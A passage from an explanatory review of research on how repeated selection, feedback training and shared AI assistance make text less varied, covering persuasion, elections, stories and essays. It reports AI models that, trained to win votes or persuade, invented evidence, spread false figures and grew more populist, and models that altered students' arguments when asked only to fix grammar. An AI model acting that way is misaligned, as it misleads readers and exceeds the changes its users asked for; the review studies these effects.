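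The definition of disinformation is also narrow. In the elections and social media tasks, it covers only numbers that don't appear in the source. For example, one article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. This measure can't distinguish careless rounding from deliberate exaggeration, and it misses false claims that contain no numbers.

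El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more votes, and misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The harms that appear therefore seem to depend a good deal on who is reading.

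These models went through their training data only once, so the experiment covers a single round of selection. Longer training can have much larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, invented evidence had risen from about one claim per case to more than six. Nearly every case contained some, so the arguments had become more alike in at least that respect.

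### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from Llama before and after it was trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. The statistical test treats these as 925 independent choices, but they came from only 38 people, half of whom judged one set of 25 pairs and half a different set of 24. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the paper reports. The participants also didn't have to spend any money.

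A simulated reader's predictions can differ from what people do. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used 2,892 pairs of headlines that the news site Upworthy had tested by showing them to visitors at random. When they asked Qwen3-8B which headline it would click, it picked the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.1%, and Qwen3-8B reached 86.5% after training on click records from earlier tests.

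The untrained Qwen model favoured headlines phrased as questions, although these drew fewer clicks. If the slogan company relied on readers like this, its pool could fill with questions that its customers don't like. The readers in *Moloch's Bargain* came from a different model, and the human test suggests that their preferences at least partly matched people's.

Training simulated readers on clicks makes their choices more accurate but doesn't necessarily protect variety. The Upworthy records contain only total clicks, not individual readers' choices, so a model that predicts those totals perfectly will still favour text with broad appeal over text that appeals strongly to a minority.

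### Why a majority should favour the middle

*Moloch's Bargain* reports no measure of text diversity in its main text or appendices, so it is unknown whether the trained models' messages became more alike. Finding out would require several pitches for each product from before and after training, and a comparison run that kept a random message from each pair. The following inference is based on how the votes work, and no experiment covered here has tested it.

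Suppose a model writes slogans about the future (A) and slogans about battery life (B) equally often, and 60% of readers prefer A. If the model perfectly imitated the slogans the researchers kept, A's share would follow the same formula as in the earlier pairwise contests. How fast it grew would depend on how the readers' votes decide each contest.

| How readers decide each contest | Chance that A beats B | Rounds for A to go from 50% to 99% |
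|---|---|---|
| One reader, drawn at random | 60% | 22 |
| Majority of 20 readers, drawn anew each time | 81% | 6 |
| Majority of a fixed panel, where 12 prefer A and 8 prefer B | 100% | 3 |

A coin toss settles ties. Adding readers makes the result more reliable, but it also turns a modest preference into a near-certain win. With a fixed panel, A always beats B even though eight readers prefer B, so B disappears as quickly as it would if nobody liked it.

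A message can also win when few readers like it best. Suppose slogans range from 0 (playful) to 10 (technical), and each reader picks the slogan closest to their own taste. Seven readers are at 2, six are at 5 and seven are at 8. A slogan at 5 beats a slogan at 2 by 13 votes to 7, because the readers at 8 also prefer it, and it beats a slogan at 8 by the same margin. Repeated voting would therefore fill the pool with slogans that only six of the 20 readers like best.

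Political scientists call this the median voter result, and it depends on everyone voting. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) proves that two candidates who each want to win by the largest margin choose the median position, provided that no voters abstain when both candidates are too far from their views. If some do abstain, the median may no longer be a stable choice. The readers in *Moloch's Bargain* had to choose one of the two messages, which favours the middle. On a real social network, people who dislike both posts can scroll past them, so a post that a minority loves has a better chance.

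The result also requires that tastes fall along one line. If three groups of equal size rank three slogans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No slogan beats both others, so the pool could keep changing without settling.

Text that appeals to the middle of an audience can still be inflammatory. Populist language, including attacks on the "radical progressive left", increased with both kinds of reader. El and Zou suggest that such language may appeal broadly across demographic groups. If so, majority voting could make campaign statements both more alike and more inflammatory.

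### When readers see one another's choices

The 20 readers voted without knowing each other's votes. Most social networks show the number of likes, which gives readers another reason to choose whatever is already popular. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how strongly language models respond to such counts.

The researchers gave simulated listeners the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each listener chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 listeners chose independently. The other 16 had 720 listeners each. In eight of these, listeners could see how many recommendations every song had received so far (weak influence). In the other eight, the list was also sorted by popularity (strong influence).

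Recommendations became much more concentrated when listeners could see the counts. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song gets all the recommendations, rose from 0.45 among independent listeners to 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence. A higher count helps a song get chosen from the list and then makes a recommendation more likely.

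Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each world's choices differed from independent ones. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human divergence under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The second ratio is smaller partly because people responded much more strongly when the list was sorted.

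These ratios are only a rough guide, since people heard the music and the models read lyrics. The models also differed widely. GPT-5 was close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. More capable models generally herded less, so the strongest current models, which were not among the 13, may be less vulnerable.

Herding strengthens selection, but it may favour a text for reasons unrelated to its quality. In the Gemma 3 4B worlds with sorted lists, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted later choices almost perfectly (correlation 0.998), while the songs' popularity among independent listeners predicted them poorly (0.118). Human choices moved back towards independent taste in the second half of 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, but the models' choices showed no consistent correction.

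This complicates the test for telling drift from selection. If the slogan company restarts its loop ten times and gets different winners, the cause could be drift, but it could also be judges copying one another. Herding can produce different winners even in a large pool, where drift is slow. To tell the two apart, the company could hide the vote counts and repeat the ten runs. If the winners then became consistent, herding was probably the cause.

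### Separate audiences

So far, one audience has judged all the texts. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when different audiences train different models.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model with DPO on preferences from simulated users. In one audience, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and in the other the proportions were reversed. The preferences came from answers that supporters of each party gave in real opinion surveys. They then asked both copies 160 new multiple-choice questions on which the parties disagreed strongly.

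The two copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences could come from randomness in training, but the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience to measure how many. In all five runs with each model, though, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers.

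Pooling the feedback largely removed the separation between the copies. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once, but disagreement fell steadily across all five levels of pooling.

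Audiences may also sort themselves. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers. Törnberg and colleagues combined both effects in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. Users tended to choose models close to their own political position, and each model then moved according to

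new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

where z is the model's current position, f is the average position expressed by its users, η is how strongly it responds to them and λ is how strongly a shared baseline at zero pulls it back. Small initial differences between the models grew as each attracted and learned from a different audience. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, most of this growth disappeared.

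For a fixed audience, the model stops moving at z = f × η/(η + λ). With the main settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, this is 83% of the way from the baseline to the audience's average. Each model therefore still moves towards the middle of its own audience.

The simulation doesn't establish that real AI companies will drift apart. The gap between models grew only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice the differences this training produced and choose between the models because of them.

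### Variety within and between audiences

Separate audiences can preserve variety across a whole population even if each audience receives less of it. The effective number of ideas can measure both. If every audience receives the same number of slogans, then

overall effective number = (effective number within audiences) × (effective number between audiences)

The number within audiences is the exponential of the average of −Σ pₖ ln pₖ over the audiences. The number between audiences is 1 when all audiences receive the same mix of ideas, and equals the number of audiences when they share no ideas. The table applies this to the slogan company's nurses, students and hikers.

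| Slogans | Within audiences | Between audiences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every audience gets the same twelve ideas | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Each audience gets four ideas of its own | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Each audience gets only its own favourite idea | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Every audience gets the same single idea | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same overall variety, but only the second involves any tailoring. Many rounds of selection would probably produce the third row if done separately for each audience, and the fourth if done with one pooled panel. A company that measured only the nurses' slogans could not tell these last two rows apart, although audience fit would probably be high in the third and zero in the fourth.

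Törnberg and colleagues' results concern only variety between audiences. Each copy gave one fixed answer per question, so the experiment couldn't show whether a copy's range of answers had narrowed. It probably had, because every simulated user preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party, which left out disagreement within parties. With a 90/10 split and the β of 0.1 they used, the ideal DPO solution described earlier would almost never give the minority's answer. Pooling the audiences makes the models' answers agree, but it doesn't preserve minority answers if the combined audience has a clear favourite.

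The song experiment shows a similar contrast. Recommendations within each world were concentrated on fewer songs, but the favoured songs often differed between worlds. The eight worlds combined therefore had more variety than any listener saw in their own.

A single model can also write differently for different audiences. *From Latent Influence to Language* (2026) describes a method that rewrote a pet insurance advertisement for two groups. The version for film fans mentioned "auditioning for an action movie", while the version for people interested in SpaceX used the phrase "came through like liftoff". This adds variety between the groups, but film fans would see little variety if every later advertisement for them also used a film metaphor.

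*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who wrote with a model's help over 200 steps. Stronger personalisation kept the authors more distinct from one another. A measure of the differences between them ended at 0.171 with full personalisation and 0.057 without any. The measure does not capture how varied each author's own writing remained.

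## Effects on creative diversity

When people write with help from a language model, readers often rate each piece more highly, but the pieces become more alike. Suppose the slogan company hires 100 freelance copywriters, and they all ask the same model for a starting idea. Most of their slogans may improve, but the company could receive fewer different ideas than if they had worked without the model.

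### Better stories that are more alike

Much of the research on this pattern starts from a short-story experiment in Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the UK to write eight sentences about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. Ninety-five worked alone, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers could request ideas.

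| Change compared with unaided writers | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (cosine × 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here means that a story suits its audience and could become a publishable book. The rise in similarity is small in absolute terms, but it is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. The interface didn't let writers paste in GPT-4's text, yet their stories were still about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers.

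The less creative writers gained the most from GPT-4's ideas. Before the task, everyone took a quick creativity test, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Among people with low scores, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and ratings of how well written they were by up to 26.6%. People with high scores gained almost nothing. The ideas therefore brought weaker writers up to the level of stronger ones but showed no sign of improving the best stories.

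Such experiments are often criticized for giving everyone the same prompt. The topics can't explain the difference between the groups, because the unaided writers had the same three. But every request for an idea also sent GPT-4 the same fixed sentence for that topic. Writers who could describe what they wanted might have received more varied ideas, so the experiment may overstate the loss of diversity in ordinary use.

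### How large the effect is

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. It found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports a difference of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI group would exceed one from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), also found that working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas.

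The effect was stronger in tasks that limit what an idea can be about than in very open ones. This partly supports the objection about prompts, since a narrow laboratory task may exaggerate what happens when people choose their own subjects. The objection is weaker for the slogan company, whose task is as narrow as most laboratory ones. The researchers also found the effect outside the laboratory, in quasi-experiments, which compare groups that nobody assigned at random. In PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they liken it to fixation, a long-known tendency for examples to limit the ideas people have afterwards. The difference now may be that so many people get their examples from the same few models at the same time.

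Not every study finds that AI reduces creative diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, some of which came from AI. Seeing AI ideas made people's ideas more diverse and left their average creativity unchanged. Participants saw the AI ideas mixed with human ones and did not ask a model for help, so AI was only one influence among several.

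### How the loss grows with adoption

A small amount of AI use can have a different effect from universal use. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Let x be the share of writers who use a particular assistant, and pick two texts at random. Both are unaided with probability (1 − x)², both are assisted with probability x², and there is one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). The average distance between texts is therefore

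diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

where H is the average distance between two unaided texts, A is the average distance between two assisted texts, and B is the average distance between an unaided text and an assisted one.

The table uses invented values, with H = 1 and A = 0.4.

| Share of writers using the assistant | Diversity if B = 0.9 | Diversity if B = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
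| 10% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When B is larger than H, assisted texts differ more from unaided texts than unaided texts differ from one another. The first few users then add ideas that people rarely have, so diversity rises slightly before it falls. Something similar may explain why AI ideas increased diversity when mixed with human ones. A small trial can also mislead, because under this formula a company that gave the assistant to 10% of its copywriters would see almost no loss in either column.

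To measure these quantities, Nguyen and colleagues collected very short stories and scientific hypotheses, such as reasons why stars might be disappearing one by one. They gathered 50 texts for each combination of task and way of working, and a single Qwen model provided all the help. As more people used the model, quality generally rose and diversity generally fell. Diversity fell fastest when users simply copied the model's answer, which also saved the most time. Texts were more varied when people edited the model's draft or had it finish their own, though still less varied than when people worked alone. Having the model finish a person's draft produced better texts than having a person edit the model's draft, but it saved almost no time, so people who want to save time have little reason to choose it.

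The effect of human involvement on variety and creativity also depends on the stage at which people contribute. In the story chains of Li and colleagues, described earlier, raters found the all-AI stories more creative than the human ones, although they were much less varied. The researchers also replaced the AI with people at a single stage. When people planned the stories, variety rose, much of the gain survived the later AI stages, and the stories remained as creative as the all-AI ones. Having people make the final revisions also raised variety but lowered creativity. Human writing or reviewing in the middle of the chain added much less variety. A plan determines what a story is about, and the AI mostly elaborated on what it received.

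### Does rewriting change only the style?

Many people write a text themselves and ask a model only to polish it. The two main studies differ on how well this preserves the diversity of the writers' ideas.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. In the first part of the study, they scored the complexity of the writing in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month. This variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Increases in AI-written text predicted later declines on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news.

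AI does not account for the whole decline. The variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT was released, perhaps because academic genres and earlier writing tools also standardise prose. After the release, it fell nearly three times as fast. The earlier trend alone does not easily explain this acceleration, but no comparable group of writers lacked access to ChatGPT, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

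The second part was a controlled test in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Sourati and colleagues report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, but their detailed results are a little less uniform. Variance fell by between 16% and 51% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and collection. It rose by 23% in the other, where Llama corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts, although that could be chance. All three models are now old, and newer ones may edit differently.

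Variance falls when writers' scores move closer together, even if everyone starts writing longer, more elaborate sentences. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, blurs the difference between lower variance and simpler writing when it describes AI use as reducing "the complexity of language".

Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, classifiers' average score for guessing an author's age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected by chance. Scores for politics, gender and personality fell less. But the classifiers were trained only on original texts. If rewriting changes the clues without removing them, classifiers trained on rewritten texts might do better.

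Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models kept the core meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion by comparing each model's revisions with the writers' own. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. They gave three newer models the same drafts and comments.

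The students made fairly small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. Even when asked to correct grammar, the models could alter an argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

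The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sourati and colleagues tested whether a rewritten text stayed close to its source, while Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether it stayed as close as the writer's own revision. A cosine of 0.95 is also weaker evidence of unchanged meaning than it sounds. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, unaided stories had an average cosine of 0.83 with GPT-4 ideas their writers had never seen, because both were about the same kind of adventure. A sentence that swaps "drawbacks" and "benefits" could easily score above 0.95. Some of the models' larger changes came from requests to expand or complete an essay, but the grammar edits show that models can also change meaning without being asked to.

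The essays provide good evidence that meaning shifts and weaker evidence that it becomes less varied. If a model moved every essay the same distance in the same direction, the distances between essays would not change. Essays lose variety only if they move towards one another, and arrows on a two-dimensional plot are a poor way to measure that.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy users were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than people without access. They felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Light users' essays resembled those of people without access. This doesn't establish that using the model lightly prevents these effects, because the researchers assigned only access at random. People chose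 how heavily to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that models increase surface variety while making the underlying ideas more alike, which they tested on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. This could be consistent with Sourati and colleagues' finding, though it sounds like the opposite, because the complexity of writing is only one aspect of its surface. Vocabulary could become richer while everyone's sentences became equally complex, much as Olmo 3's stories gained different phrases while their meanings converged.

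### Stories by people and by models

Experiments on assisted writing can't show how varied stories are when a model writes them alone. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories by amateur writers on Reddit. For each of 44 prompts, the study used two stories from each model and two human stories. The human stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author was likely to have copied the other.

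One study compared plots instead of scoring creativity. People read three stories written for the same prompt and chose which of two had a plot more like the third. When the third story was by a model, they chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. When the third was by a human, they still chose a model's story over another human's in 73% of judgments, though this figure comes from only 11 sets of stories.

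The researchers then automated the comparison so they could use 53,240 sets. When one candidate was by the same writer or model as the reference story, that candidate won between 80% and 90% of the time for most models, but 31% of the time for the human stories, which had different authors. Both figures would be 50% if all the stories were equally different.

Human stories resemble a model's story more than they resemble one another, as one would expect if the model writes something close to an average story. Picture the human stories as points scattered around a centre. The average squared distance from a point to the centre is half the average squared distance between two points. A model that always writes near the centre will therefore seem fairly close to every human writer, even though it covers very little of the range of human stories. Small Olmo models did not show this pattern. Their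 stories were also alike, but they were about as far from a given human story as another human story was.

The shared prompts strengthen this study because they gave the people and the models the same starting point. However, the human stories were selected by readers rather than sampled at random, since each had at least 100 upvotes. If readers favour familiar plots, this selection would make the human stories look less varied than amateur writing is, but if they reward surprise, it would make them look more varied.

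### A model of linguistic monoculture

Few experiments follow the same writers for long enough to show where repeated use leads. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* approaches the question mathematically. It describes an author's style by how often they use each of a set of features, such as particular words or constructions. In every round, the author moves a fraction α of the way towards a target style:

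new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × target style

If all authors use the same model and face the same rewards, they have the same target. If two authors also adapt at the same speed α, subtracting one's equation from the other's removes the target, so the difference between their styles shrinks to 1 − α of its previous size in every round. With α = 0.1, 35% of the original difference remains after ten rounds and 10% after 22. The difference keeps decaying exponentially until everyone writes in the same style. If authors adapt at different speeds, the slowest one determines how soon they all write alike.

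The outcome changes when authors have incentives of their own. Each author's target is then

target style = (1 − λ) × author's preferred style + λ × model's style

The conformity weight λ runs from 0, where authors ignore the model's style, to 1, where they adopt it completely. Styles still settle exponentially fast, but each author's style settles at a different point. If everyone has the same λ, the final difference between two authors' styles is 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. Diversity measured by squared distances is then (1 − λ)² times what it would be if everyone wrote in their preferred style. That is 25% when λ is 0.5 and 1% when λ is 0.9. Author-specific incentives therefore guarantee some variety, but strong pressure to conform can make it negligible.

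Retraining the shared model on the authors' texts doesn't change these limits when everyone has the same λ. It moves the common style towards the authors' average but leaves the distances between authors unchanged. This result assumes that retraining uses every text, rather than only those a judge selects as the best.

The paper then lets authors choose λ. An author gains from resembling the model's style (weight b), for example because reviewers find it clear, but dislikes abandoning their own style (weight c) and values being different from other authors (weight θ). If these weights are the same for everyone and the authors' styles differ from the model's in unrelated ways, then

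λ that authors choose = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ that is best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

with λ set to zero when b − θ or b − 2θ is negative. The group's formula counts θ twice because a difference between two authors benefits both of them, while each author considers only their own benefit. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, authors choose a λ of 2/3, although 1/2 would be better for the group. They keep 11% of their diversity instead of 25%.

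If θ is zero, the two formulas give the same answer, and conformity does no harm. This makes precise the objection that genres, style guides and spell-checkers have always standardised writing. Readers don't miss variety in the layout of an invoice or the spelling of "necessary", and readers of scientific abstracts probably value clarity more than individual style. But θ is much larger for poems or slogans, where being different is part of the point. Nobody has measured λ or θ for real writers, so the model can't predict how far writing will converge. The model also covers only style, and authors could in principle keep their own ideas while writing in the same way.

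### When a higher average is worth the loss

Losing some variety may be worthwhile if each text improves, depending partly on how many texts a person will use. Someone who reads one story benefits from the higher average quality and never sees the other stories that resemble it, but someone who reads fifty will notice the repetition.

The effect of a model's help also depends on how many texts there are to choose from. Suppose the quality of unaided slogans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a model's help raises the average to 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.7. These values are invented, but the pattern resembles Doshi and Hauser's results, in which help improved the work of weaker writers but not that of the strongest.

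| Slogans to choose from | Expected quality of the best, unaided | Expected quality of the best, with help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 |

If a company's copywriters produce only one slogan, a language model's help clearly makes it better. If the company picks the best of ten, the help makes almost no difference, and if it picks the best of 100, it would do better without the model, provided that its judges can recognise the best slogan. The more a company relies on choosing the best of many candidates, the more it loses when they are all about equally good.

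Variety in ideas can matter even when every slogan scores equally well. If the company has misjudged what its customers want, 100 versions of one idea would probably all fail, but some of 100 different ideas may still work.

### From shared use to repeated selection

There is much less evidence about selection in creative writing than about shared use of a language model. The experiments with assisted writers and the studies of polished texts both concern shared use. Li and colleagues' chains add repeated revision, and the monoculture model adds repeated adaptation, but neither involves selecting some texts and discarding the rest.

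One exception is the experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, described earlier, in which participants chose and extended their neighbours' stories. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), a version of the same study, also reports readers' ratings of the stories' creativity on a scale from 1 to 5. Over the experiment, ratings rose by 0.46 in the AI-only networks and by 0.26 in the mixed ones, but did not improve in the human-only networks. The mixed networks also ended with the most diverse stories. Quality and variety can therefore rise together under repeated selection, at least when people and a model both contribute.

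Selection may also have narrowed the model's ideas before any writer asks for help. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that 11 words, including the names Elias and Elara, "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", occurred in 88.3% of 20,000 stories collected from four models using five prompts. These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but they appear in preference data that the developers of all four models probably used. Even among the stories used in later training, lighthouse stories are a small minority. A small set of preferred examples may have had a large influence, though finding the words in that data doesn't prove that it caused the repetition.

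Higher ratings for assisted writing could also turn shared use of a model into repeated selection. Doshi and Hauser describe a social dilemma in which each writer has a reason to use the model, even though the stories become less varied as a whole when everyone does. Suppose half the slogan company's copywriters use a model, and assisted slogans win 55% of their contests against unaided ones. If the company gives the next round's work to the winners, the share of assisted slogans would rise from 50% to 73% after ten rounds and 99% after 45, under the earlier contest formula. With the invented distances used above and B = 0.9, diversity would fall from 0.80 to 0.64 after ten rounds and 0.41 after 45. This calculation leaves out any preference for particular ideas among the assisted slogans, which would reduce diversity further.

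## Effects on persuasion and manipulation

If companies keep whichever messages change the most minds, readers may see the same few appeals from many sources. No study covered here measures both the variety of persuasive text and its effect on people over several rounds of selection, but researchers have studied many of the steps separately.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction. Manipulation is harder to define. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, by Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), cites a definition of manipulation as persuasion for malicious purposes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead separates two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the methods a model uses,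 and the researchers estimate it by counting manipulative cues in the model's text. Outcome harm is the resulting change in people's beliefs or behaviour, measured against people who only read information cards.

Selection by votes, clicks or changed opinions depends only on how people respond to the text. The slogan "Two days on one charge" may sell phones whether or not it is true, so a company that keeps its most effective slogans could keep both honest and misleading ones.

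### Argument collapse

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested whether models offer as many different arguments as people do. They took 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times* and had five models answer the same questions. They also used 448 longer essays from the *Boston Review*. The models wrote 23,381 essays in three settings:

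- **Vanilla.** The model received only the debate question and wrote one essay per request.
- **Diversified.** The model wrote a whole set of essays at once, with instructions to make their claims, support and structure as different as possible.
- **Position-guided.** The model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote from that person's perspective.

Another model extracted the main argument and supporting arguments from each essay and judged which ones substantially overlapped. Larger groups naturally contain more overlaps, so the researchers calculated how likely each argument was to have no match in a sample of fixed size:

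chance of no match = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number of other arguments that match the one being scored, m is the sample size, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a group of ten, an argument with two matches has a 28% chance of being unique in a sample of five that includes it. The group's unique rate is the average of this chance over all its arguments.

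In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' in the vanilla setting. Each model contributed one representative argument per debate, so the second figure measures agreement between models. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument.

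Essays that reach the same conclusion can support it in different ways. To test this, Kim and colleagues used 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument.

| Essays sharing a main argument | Unique supporting arguments |
|---|---|
| People | 41.0% |
| Models, vanilla | 9.1% |
| Models, diversified | 22.9% |
| Five models, each writing as the same person | 6.8% |
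| One model writing as different people | 18.4% |

People more often cited a specific case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models more often used general principles and phrases like "research indicates". The gap was similar in the *Boston Review*, where 42.2% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 16.3% of the models'.

Asking for diversity helped more with main arguments. The unique rate rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which was higher than the human rate. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8% of those made by only one person. Many of the models' new arguments matched nothing in the human essays, but each debate had only about five human writers, so this doesn't mean the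 arguments were bad.

The newspaper presumably invited its writers partly because they disagreed, so a random group of people might have offered less varied main arguments. This selection should affect the supporting arguments less, since the writers who made them had already reached the same conclusion.

Automatic judges could make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues tested six, including two reward models trained on human preferences, and all six tended to prefer essays with common main arguments to essays with unique ones. They did so in 59% to 75% of debates, although one of the twelve comparisons was not statistically significant. A company that selected essays with these judges would therefore tend to lose rare arguments first. But the judges only rated text, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether common arguments persuade more people.

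### What selection for persuasion favours

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of mind directly. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and tested several ways to make the models more persuasive.

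| Change to the model | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Training it to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, developers' own versions | 0.63 |
| Asking it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.43 |

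The second and third rows involve a form of selection. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, and a program sent the highest-scoring reply. They suggest this helped less with commercial models because those models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. Diversity collapse can therefore limit the gains from selection, as it can when choosing the best of 100 slogans.

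The most successful approach was to make many factual claims. Instructions to give facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values worked worse than that prompt. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

Selection for persuasion probably favours a recurring strategy, but it is unknown whether it also favours the same facts, because the researchers counted claims without comparing them across conversations. Models that rely on the supporting arguments found by Kim and colleagues could easily give thousands of people much the same case.

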